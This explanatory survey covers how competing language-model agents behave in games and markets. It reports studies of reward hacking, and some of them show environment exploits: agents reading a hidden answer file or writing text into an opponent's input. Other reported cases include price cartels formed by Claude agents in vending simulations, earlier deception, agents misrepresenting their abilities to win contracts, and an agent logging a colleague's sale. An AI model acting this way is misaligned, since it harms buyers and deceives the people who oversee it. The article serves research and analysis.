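# Reward hacking and strategic behaviour by competing language-model agents

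## Competing agents, repeated games and reward hacking

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads about a situation, writes an action, and then reads the result. Researchers and companies have used such agents as shopkeepers, bidders, price-setters and programmers, and the agents increasingly deal with other agents whose goals conflict with theirs. Game theory and machine-learning research on reward hacking both help explain how they behave. Game theory is the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, and it explains why rivals sometimes fight and sometimes cooperate in a way that benefits them but harms everyone else. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the objective it was given in a way that defeats the purpose of that objective.

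### The agent loop

In *Project Vend*, Claude's developer Anthropic and the safety-testing firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in an Anthropic office for about a month. They told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Willison's post on the project, the model could keep notes, search the web, talk to customers and set prices.

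In each round of such a loop, the program assembles an input from the standing instructions (the rules and the goal) and often a persona (a role or set of preferences, such as "first-time homebuyer"). It adds the memory, which is whatever record of earlier rounds the program includes, and new observations, such as today's stock or a rival's latest price. The model writes text, the program turns the text into an action, and the shop or simulation responds. That response goes into the next input. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) represents the cycle as two functions of the current observation and action. One gives the next observation, and the other gives a reward, a number that measures success. When two agents compete, each one's action affects what the other observes next.

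The model does not change between rounds, so anything an agent has learned about its rival is in the prompt, and an experimenter can remove it by leaving out lines. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used this method in matches of 100 rounds between players who each chose blue or yellow. In one condition, the prompt stated that the opponent would stay the same throughout. In the other, it stated that the opponent would change, and it left out the history of any particular opponent. The prompt also included a one-sentence persona of a human "with limited ability to compute optimal strategies".

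An agent can adapt its play in three ways. The quickest is through its input alone, which changes as the record of past rounds grows. When Roth and colleagues let models keep their memory over ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, some models took several games to find a file containing the answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The models were not retrained, and clearing their memory would have removed the habit.

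A slower way to change an agent's behaviour is to rewrite its instructions, which can be done by the agent itself, another model or a selection process. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Ying and colleagues in which bidding agents that could revise their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. These changes outlast a single match, but anyone can read them. Fine-tuning, which is further training that alters the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), leaves no such readable record. It can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work by El and Zou in which fine-tuning models to win an audience's approval also raised their rate of harmful behaviour.

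### The prisoner's dilemma

The blue-and-yellow game is a prisoner's dilemma with neutral names for the moves, blue for "cooperate" and yellow for "defect". Each cell gives the agent's points first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, so both defect and earn 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each have earned by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition that defecting alone must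 earn more than mutual cooperation, which must earn more than mutual defection, which must earn more than cooperating alone. Games with this tension, for two or more players, are called social dilemmas.

Repeating the game changes the reasoning because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. But if both players know that round 100 is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Round 99 then can't affect what comes after it, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also pointed out that a game of indefinite length is different, and that a fixed chance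 of ending after each round works like a fixed discount on later payoffs.

Nash described a strategy for the indefinite game that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls GRIM: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor d, the weight between 0 and 1 given to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With the table's payoffs, steady cooperation against GRIM is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). Defecting brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good whenever d is one third or more. At d = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5, but at d = 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 4.33, so the threat fails.

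Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, however patient they are, and an agent cannot use a punishment strategy if its input omits the other player's last move.

Language models follow this logic unevenly. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied the discount factor in a donation game, where one player can give up some of its payoff to benefit another. Most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more as the factor rose from 0.1 through 0.5 to 0.99. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Google's Gemini models became less forgiving. After cooperating with a player who defected, they returned to cooperation 1.7% of the time, down from 3.4%. At 75%, they defected unconditionally,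 which is optimal in theory, while OpenAI's models cooperated unconditionally. An equilibrium is therefore useful for evaluating a language-model agent's choices, but it is a poor way to predict what a given model will do.

### Competing on price

Many of the market experiments use Bertrand competition, a model in which sellers compete by choosing prices. In the simplest version, two petrol stations sell the same fuel and pay the same wholesale price, and every customer goes to the cheaper station. At any shared price above cost, either station can nearly double its sales by cutting its price slightly. The only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its price, is for both to charge cost. If the products differ somewhat, some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, and the equilibrium price is above cost but below the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

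For the sellers, this resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Buyers pay more when the sellers cooperate. Economists call a price above the one-round Nash equilibrium supracompetitive. Collusion is explicit when sellers message each other to arrange high prices or divide up a market, and tacit when their reactions to one another keep prices high without any communication. The threat of a price war deters undercutting as GRIM deters defection above, though the payoffs depend on how demand responds to price.

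Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three to eight agents faced identical wholesale prices and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by round 3. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, since sellers who had competed prices down to cost would match too. The two cases can be distinguished by how far the price is above the one-round equilibrium.

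### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, from a proxy, the reward the system actually optimises. A policy π is a rule that says what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness, and J(π) is the total reward one can expect from following it, with later rewards discounted. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

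J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms, because the omitted room is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

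That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on one day in ten, the proxy averages 0.1 and the true reward 1.1. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic on one day in five, the proxy doubles to 0.2, but the true reward falls to 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

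Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if a given agent may never find that change. Nearly every proxy meets this condition, so the definition doesn't help identify which ones will cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a threshold on the true reward instead. In the version given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a shop, the reference policy might be how an ordinary honest manager would run it. Both definitions hold the environment fixed, but in a market the environment includes rivals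 who adapt, so a proxy that was harmless against one set of competitors may be harmful against another.

### Three problems under one name

Outside the formal work, researchers use "reward hacking" loosely. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some researchers reserve the term for behaviour during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for attacks on the measurement itself and calls the broader category specification gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining the different mechanisms into a single rate. With competing agents, it is especially important to distinguish three things.

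One form of reward hacking is winning by exploiting a fault in the environment instead of playing the game as intended. Roth and colleagues planted such faults so that a program could detect with certainty when an agent used one. In their two-player games, one hidden file exposed both agents' instructions, and another let an agent write text into its opponent's input.

An agent can also reach its stated goal by means the designer would reject, even when the environment works as built. In the standard example, retold by Dharna, Lu and colleagues in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players by 20% on average. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built an office version in which a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of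 the quarter. The valid sales will not close the gap, but the records system lets the agent log a colleague's sale as its own. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found such behaviour even in leading models that had not been trained for the task at hand.

Dharna and colleagues admit that the line between a fault in the environment and a badly chosen goal is "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environments jointly specify a task. The boat's scoring rule, for example, might have been harmless if the targets had not reappeared. They keep the distinction because a designer would fix the bug in the first case and revise the reward in the second. One of their cases involves several learning agents. A training method called PAIRED rewards an adversary for making tasks that one agent can do and another cannot. In a robotics version, the adversary apparently learned to tell the two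 agents apart and pushed much harder on the one it was supposed to challenge fairly. This widened the gap in scores without producing useful training.

Selection can also cause harm that no agent is pursuing. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged agents for the length of their output and replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of profitable ones. The resulting population mostly gave wrong answers. They decline to call this reward hacking because the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they had no specification to exploit. Better instructions about honesty would not obviously help, since the payment rule determines which instructions survive.

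### When the goal is only profit

Price-fixing is harder to classify. Vending-Bench is Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the instruction was simply to maximise the bank balance after one simulated year. An agent that forms a cartel under that instruction has arguably done what it was told. The formal definition supports this reading if profit is both the proxy and the true objective, because the two then never disagree. If the true objective also counts buyers' gains, a cartel can be reward hacking. Suppose that honest competition brings the sellers 10 and the buyers 30, while a cartel brings the sellers 25 and the buyers 5. The cartel raises the proxy from 10 to 25 but cuts the true reward from 40 to 30. The definition doesn't specify whose interests belong in the true objective.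 Even a shop owner who welcomed the cartel's profits might object if it led to a fine.

The opposing argument is that instructions carry unstated limits. Anthropic's example is "buy me new shoes", which any reasonable person takes to include a size and a budget. Similarly, a human manager told to maximise profit does not normally take that as permission to break competition law. On this view, the agent has misread its instruction, even if it followed every word. One reply is that a model may treat a simulated market as a game whose rules allow aggressive tactics.

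The models' behaviour suggests that the instruction determines less than either side supposes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier Claude models and showed none of the deception testers had seen before, although the goal was still to maximise money. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that Anthropic traced the earlier conduct to business-specific training and to training meant to harden the model against adversarial agents, and that the conduct disappeared once Anthropic left this training out. By Andon Labs' account, however, Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels. Even so, a change in training evidently altered the behaviour a great deal while the goal stayed the same. Opus 4.8 also made less money on the benchmark than its predecessors.

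## How persona and goal instructions change what an agent competes for

Experimenters can also keep the model fixed and change only its prompt. The prompt may contain both a persona and a goal instruction, which tells the agent what counts as winning. If the prompt does not specify how much of one to give up for the other, the model has to choose.

### A house auction with personas

Jiang, Xiong and Liu (2025), in *HARBOR*, built an auction to study this. Three bidders, each starting with $1,000,000, compete for ten houses sold one after another. In the persona experiments, all three run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly the same each time it receives the same input.

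Every house has a public description and starting price. It also has a true value, which the instructions define as its resale value in the wider market. Bidders never see the true value and work instead from an estimate 10% above it. If a house has a true value of $500, the estimate is $550, so a bidder who trusts the estimate and pays $540 loses $40.

The persona goes into the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. The ten personas include first-time homebuyers, downsizers, investors and people looking for a rural home. The researchers wrote 40 fictional house listings to suit them, in the style of the property site Redfin. The same prompt gives every bidder the "primary objective" of finishing with a higher profit than all the others.

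Before the first sale, each agent gives every house a priority from 1 (expendable) to 3 (essential). Bidding on a house opens at the starting price, and each agent must either raise the current bid or drop out. The last agent left wins the house and pays its final bid, and the losers pay nothing. After each sale, every agent revises its priorities based on its remaining budget, the houses still to come, what everyone has won so far and its current guess at each rival's persona.

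Jiang and colleagues score a bidder by its profit ratio:

R = Σ (true value − winning bid), over the houses the bidder won ÷ Σ (true value − starting price), over all the houses

The ratio's denominator is the maximum profit, which a bidder would make by winning every house at its starting price. Suppose there are only two houses, with true values of $500 and $400, and both start at $200. The maximum profit is $300 + $200 = $500. A bidder who wins the first house for $350 and loses the second makes $150, a ratio of 30%. If every house sells, the bidders' ratios add up to 100% minus the share of the maximum profit that went to the sellers because bidding raised prices.

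### What the personas did to bids and profits

In the first experiment, each of the two rivals had a persona that matched three of the ten houses, and the main agent had none. Both rivals gave their matching houses the top priority score of 3 in every round and kept raising their bids on them. The agent without a persona gave top priority to whichever houses came up next. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personas divert agents from "rational, profit-driven bidding". But ranking houses by order of sale is not profit-driven either, since a bidder could use each house's estimated value and starting price to rank them by expected margin.

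The second experiment measured profit, with two matching houses for each persona. The researchers rotated the personas among the agents so that no single persona would drive the result.

| Condition | Main agent | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent has no persona | 34.56% | 24.59% | 24.08% | 27.74% |
| All three have different personas | 31.75% | 32.35% | 23.60% | 29.23% |
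| Main agent shares a persona with Rival 2 | 26.81% | 29.72% | 22.88% | 26.47% |
| All three share one persona | 25.22% | 21.66% | 18.97% | 21.95% |

The main agent earned 2.81 points less with a persona than without one. Average profit fell from 29.23% to 21.95% as more bidders shared a persona, because bidders who want the same houses bid against each other and the extra money goes to the sellers. Assuming every house sold, the three bidders together kept about 88% of the possible profit when their personas differed and about 66% when all three shared one.

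Giving the main agent its own persona also raised the average, from 27.74% to 29.23%, because Rival 1 gained nearly eight points. So a persona may have hurt the agent that had it while helping the group, perhaps because bidders with different tastes compete less with each other.

These numbers come from five runs per condition, and the table gives no measure of spread, but differences between agents in the same position give a rough idea of the noise. When all three agents had different personas, the two rivals had the same model and budget, yet their profit rates differed by 8.75 points. When all three shared a persona, the best and worst of them were 6.25 points apart. A persona effect of 2.81 points is smaller than either gap, so it could easily be chance, or a result of the order in which the agents bid. The loss from a shared persona is more credible because it is larger, it grows from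 one condition to the next, and basic economics predicts it. The best-supported finding is that agents pursue the houses their persona favours, since this shows up directly in their priorities and bids. All the agents used the same underlying model, though, so the results don't show how hard another model would compete for a house it had been told to like.

### Personas against stated payoffs

The best bid in an auction is hard to identify because so much depends on judgement. In *When Personas Override Payoffs*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) instead used one-round games in which they set every payoff. Four agents play different roles, and each chooses between two actions: an industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or does not, an environmental activist campaigns or stays quiet, and a citizen pays extra for green products or buys cheap ones. The outcome is called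 a "Green Transition" if all four choose the green action and a "Tragedy of the Commons" if none does.

Each of the 53 scenarios has a short story and a payoff table for the 16 possible combinations of actions. In 41 of them, the all-green outcome is a Nash equilibrium and the all-tragedy outcome is not. In the other 12, mostly economic crises, the reverse is true. In one of these, a debt crisis, the industrialist earns at least 9.5 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

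Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the agents had personas or were neutral, numbered players, and whether they saw the payoff table or had to guess the incentives from the story. The personas were brief. The industrialist's included the line "You prefer profitability and flexibility" and a warning that repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation. Four small open-weight models played every scenario five times in each condition: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and Qwen2.5 in versions with 7 and 32 billion. The table gives the share of games that ended in a Nash equilibrium when the agents could see the payoffs.

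| Model | Tragedy games, personas | Tragedy games, no personas | Green games, personas | Green games, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 0% | 65.0% | 97.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 0% | 90.0% | 74.6% | 16.6% |

In the tragedy games, no group with personas reached an equilibrium, even when the payoffs were shown. When the payoffs were hidden, the equilibrium rate was zero with or without personas, except for 6.7% with Qwen-7B.

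A single agent out of four can keep a game from reaching equilibrium, so a rate of zero doesn't mean that every agent ignored its incentives. If each agent independently chose its best action 80% of the time, the group would reach equilibrium in only 41% of games, and one activist who always campaigned could bring the rate to zero. With personas and visible payoffs, the tragedy games ended in neither the all-green nor the all-tragedy outcome, so within each group some agents took the green action and others did not. In one example, a Qwen-7B agent with an industrialist persona noted from the table that polluting had a payoff of 15 or 14, and polluted. Its game counts as a failure even though this agent followed its payoffs.

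Personas shifted agents towards green more clearly when the agents had only the story to guide them. In that setting, groups with personas all chose green in 28% to 58% of the tragedy games, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 27% for groups without personas.

The green games cast doubt on the idea that removing personas lets a model reason strategically. An agent that worked out equilibria from the payoff table would do well in both kinds of game. Without personas and with the payoffs visible, Qwen-32B reached equilibrium in 90% of the tragedy games but only 16.6% of the green games. With the payoffs hidden, it reached equilibrium in 96.1% of the green games. So it seems to have moved towards the self-interested action in general, even where its own payoffs did not favour that action. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that a table of 16 outcomes may be more than the models can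 process reliably.

The Qwen models' behaviour changes a great deal with the presentation in both kinds of game. Mistral loses its coordination in the green games when it sees payoffs without a persona, but never reaches equilibrium in the tragedy games. Llama hardly changes. A persona prompt can therefore have a large effect in one model family and almost none in another, although three families of small models are a limited basis for a typology.

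The comparison also changes two things at once, because the neutral prompt removed the persona and told agents that they were players in a strategic game who should choose on the basis of the payoffs. Some of the difference may therefore come from the new goal. A cleaner test would keep the persona and add the goal. Manoranjan and Gaikwad wrote such a prompt, which told agents with personas to maximise their numerical payoff and use the persona only for style. It was one of seven wordings they tried, and across all seven a typical scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes, with a maximum of five. That count shows that results vary from prompt to prompt, but it does not isolate the effect of the added goal.

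### When the prompt raises the stakes

The wording of a goal can also change how agents behave when none of them has a persona. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put four leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, into a group discussion under neutral names such as "Agent A". In each round, the agents read the whole discussion so far and simultaneously wrote new proposals. The competitive prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, in which the loser would get nothing and be "removed from the platform". It also stated that the agent's first priority was to complete the task. The comparison was an ordinary debate without the threat.

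The researchers measured what they call over-competition by having a language model score each answer from 0 to 4 on four behaviours: puffery (inflated claims about one's own proposal), incendiary tone, aggressiveness towards other agents, and sycophancy. The over-competition score is the average of these four scores.

On short persuasive essays, the overall score rose from 0.27 to 1.18. Puffery rose from 0.50 to 1.80, incendiary tone from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggressiveness from 0.14 to 1.17, while sycophancy fell slightly. The overall score rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on open-ended research proposals, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on hard search questions with a single correct answer. Ma and colleagues suggest that tasks with no correct answer leave more room for this behaviour.

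The quality of the work also fell. The essays' factuality score, based on checking individual claims against web search results, dropped from 0.50 to 0.26, and the research proposals' score dropped from 0.28 to 0.10. Accuracy on the search questions fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20. The essays drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%, though the research proposals drifted somewhat less often than before.

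The boasting could be seen as ordinary competition rather than over-competition, because the prompt let an agent win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and boasting is a familiar way to get a proposal adopted. But the prompt also put the task first, and a less accurate essay does the task less well. The drop in factuality is therefore better evidence of harm than the behaviour score, which depends on what another model classes as puffery. The experiment doesn't separate the threat of removal from the rest of the wording, so a milder prompt with a single winner might have had much the same effect.

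Feedback from a judge reduced the behaviour. Ma and colleagues added another model that scored each proposal on qualities such as novelty and feasibility and gave advice after every round. The over-competition score fell from 1.18 to 0.71 for the essays and from 1.15 to 0.55 for the research proposals, and topic drift in the essays dropped to 9.1%. Factuality in the essays rose to 0.36, still well below its level in the ordinary debate. But accuracy on the search questions halved, from 0.20 to 0.10. The researchers think the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs.

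Having the agents vote on the worst proposal worked about as well as the fair judge, with an average of about 0.70 for the essays. However, the agents began to compete over the votes. Over three rounds of the essay debates, the score for scapegoating (running down a rival to protect oneself) rose from 0.08 to 0.42. When the judge always favoured one agent, aggressiveness fell but flattery rose, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude, as the agents adapted to whoever they thought was deciding.

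### Do personas make agents irrational?

Jiang and colleagues compare a persona to an emotional bias in a bidder. The comparison assumes that the bidder should want only profit. But a retired couple might reasonably pay up to $30,000 above resale value for a single-storey house near their family. If their agent buys it for $10,000 above resale value, the purchase counts as a $10,000 loss in the profit ratio, although the couple are $20,000 better off by their own standards. An agent that ignored their wishes and bought whichever house had the best margin would score higher on profit but leave them with a house they didn't want. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, profit would then be the hackable proxy and the persona would be part of the true reward.

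HARBOR's prompt weakens this defence because it makes profit the primary objective. On a strict reading, the persona should matter only when two houses offer the same expected profit. But the prompt also describes the agent as, say, a downsizer, and a model could reasonably take that as a request to buy a smaller house. The prompt doesn't state how much extra a house that matches the persona is worth to the buyer. If it gave a figure of $30,000, a rational agent would bid up to its estimate of the house's true value plus $30,000, and an experimenter could count bids far above or below that limit as mistakes. HARBOR also measures how many matching houses each bidder wins, but the persona comparison reports only profit, so it shows how much money the persona cost the buyer but not whether the buyer got more matching houses in return.

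Manoranjan and Gaikwad's games are a better test, because in game theory a payoff is supposed to include everything a player cares about. If an activist dislikes pollution, the payoffs should already reflect that. By that standard, an agent that sees the table and takes the lower payoff has made an error. But the persona and the table can contradict each other. The prompt describes an activist who presses for ambitious climate action, while the payoff table in the same prompt may reward silence. An agent that campaigns anyway may be resolving a conflict that the experimenters wrote into its instructions.

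In one crisis scenario with hidden payoffs, a Qwen-7B agent playing an industrialist acknowledged that polluting would be more profitable and that regulation was suspended, but it chose clean production, citing long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility. Its persona description included a preference for profitability, so the choice did not fit the financial incentive or the persona very well. The model may have been responding to what "responsible industrialist" tends to mean in its training data.

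Another way to test the preference interpretation is to change the prompt's wording. A real preference should stay the same when only the labels change, as they did in one of the seven prompt versions, for example from "Industrialist" to "Business Leader". If that version alone changed the outcome, it would count against the preference interpretation. But other versions made the characters more extreme, which should change their choices, and the published count combines all seven, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Manoranjan and Gaikwad say the variation is systematic and cite a test that found no significant difference between the models (p = 0.27). That test compares the models with one another, so it can't separate the effect of wording from chance variation between runs.

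A persona can also affect how agents treat each other. *From Single to Societal* (2025) paired an agent that had a persona with one that had none, and measured how readily each gave way to the other. The study found persona-related biases in both trust and insistence. A buyer's preference for a rural home would not explain why their agent gave way more easily or was trusted less by other agents.

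## How memory of past rounds changes play

An agent's persona and goal usually stay the same throughout a match, but its memory grows with every round. In recent experiments, longer memory has turned steady cooperation into lasting retaliation. It has also led pairs of agents to keep breaking a rule together after they stopped being rewarded for it.

### What an agent's memory contains

The simplest memory is the raw history, a list of past moves and payoffs that the program copies into the prompt. The history length is the number of past rounds on that list. With a history length of 2, an agent's prompt in round 50 lists only rounds 48 and 49.

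An agent can also write notes for itself, such as a reflection after each round or the files of plans and insights that some pricing agents keep. Notes are shorter than the raw history, but they contain the agent's interpretation of it. A note that a rival can't be trusted stays in the prompt even if the program deletes the moves that led to it. Agents that talk to each other can also reread their shared chat.

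In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, they removed the program's defections from the history in some runs, but left any reflections the agents had written unchanged. Cooperation still fell by 5.1 percentage points after the deletion, compared with 5.4 points in runs with no deletion. After the deletion, it fell by 9.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 0.8 points among those that didn't, which is consistent with the reflections preserving distrust. But it also fell by 7.8 points among reflecting agents whose history was left intact. Because the program kept defecting, defection remained the best reply, so the experiment can't show whether removing past defections from the history would restore cooperation with a willing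 partner.

### Why longer memory should help

An agent needs only a little memory to reward cooperation and punish defection. With a history length of 1, it can play GRIM by cooperating if both players cooperated in the last round and defecting otherwise. After either player defects once, the agent defects in every later round, because the round before always contains a defection.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. GPT-4o's answers amounted to GRIM, a strategy of cooperating only if both players have cooperated so far. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated unless it had cooperated in the previous round and the other player had defected. If two copies of GPT-4o followed these rules and one defected by accident, both would defect from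 then on. After the same accident, two copies of Claude would take turns exploiting each other, because the player exploited in one round would defect in the next while the other cooperated.

A longer history ought to help with such accidents, because it lets an agent distinguish a single slip from a habit. In theory, the agent can also still use any strategy that worked with one round, since an agent that sees 80 rounds can ignore 79 of them. But a longer history also gives the agent more past offences to punish. When Pal and colleagues showed the models two rounds instead of one, Claude no longer always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. It defected if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. The other four models still cooperated.

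Earlier research on memory and cooperation is also divided. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) cites models in which long memory stabilises cooperation, others in which it traps players in cycles of punishment, and others in which an intermediate length works best. Most of that work fixed in advance how players use their memory, whereas a language model has to interpret the record of past moves.

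### History length in four social dilemmas

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of how memory of past rounds changes play. The test used seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and four games.

| Game | Players | Each earns if all cooperate | Each earns if all defect | A lone defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
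| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2 | up to 6 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust game | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 or 6, depending on role |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also takes 2 from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it in a pool, which grows by half before all three share it. In the trust game, one of the two players earns less by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, so the game is not quite a social dilemma on the payoffs listed. Mutual defection is still its only equilibrium in a single round.

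The agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They read in the prompt that the opponent would stay the same, that another round would follow with a 99% chance, that the goal was the highest long-run total, and that they should reason briefly before each move. In theory, these terms strongly favour cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation against GRIM earns an expected 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000 points, while defecting at once earns 300 + 9,900 = 10,200.

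The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in five of the 28 combinations of model and game, averaged over three runs.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
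| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

A little memory of past rounds usually helps cooperation a great deal, as theory predicts, but adding more often reduces it. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, cooperated in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma moves with a history length of 2 rounds and in 20.6% with a length of 80. Most of that drop came between 3 and 5 rounds, so even a fairly short prompt can cause it.

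Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations as degraded. In these, cooperation was 3 to 85 points lower at a length of 80 than at 2. They call the other ten "memory immune", meaning at least 95% cooperation at every length. That label is a little generous, since most of the ten fall below 95% at length 0 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B drops to 90.2% in the trust game at length 10. The game matters as much as the model. Only two of the seven models declined in the prisoner's dilemma, while five declined in the traveler's dilemma, five in the public goods game and six in the trust game. GPT-OSS-20B's collapse is therefore an extreme case for the prisoner's dilemma, where the five models that did not decline almost always cooperated once they could see a single round.

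### How long the games really lasted

The study describes 500-round interactions that continued with probability 0.99, but these figures are inconsistent. A game with a 1% chance of ending after each round lasts 100 rounds on average, and only about 0.7% of such games, or about five of the 756 main runs, would reach round 500. Yet the paper quotes an agent's reasoning from round 500 and reports 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 756 times 500. The games seem to have run for a fixed 500 rounds, with the 99% chance appearing only in the prompt.

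The agents had no way of knowing this, so their incentives were still as described. But the averages give a lot of weight to late rounds, which few real games of this kind would reach and when feuds have had the most time to set in. The paper also reports payoffs discounted at 0.99 per round, which corrects for this. As memory length rose from 2 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 189 to 114 when every round counted equally, and from 193 to 134 with discounting. The loss is smaller with discounting, which matches the horizon the agents expected, but it is still large.

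All the players in each game ran on the same model, so a model that was quick to retaliate always faced others that were equally quick. This is close to the worst case for an accidental defection. The results are weak evidence about markets where different models meet, and none of the seven models was among the leading models of 2026.

### What causes the decline

Liu and colleagues first counted words in the agents' reasoning. With a history length of 80, the ratio of forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", to terms about risk and past patterns was higher in the immune combinations (0.504) than in the degraded ones (0.340). This is weak evidence about causes, because the forward-looking list includes phrases for mutual and continued cooperation, which agents will use more often when they are cooperating.

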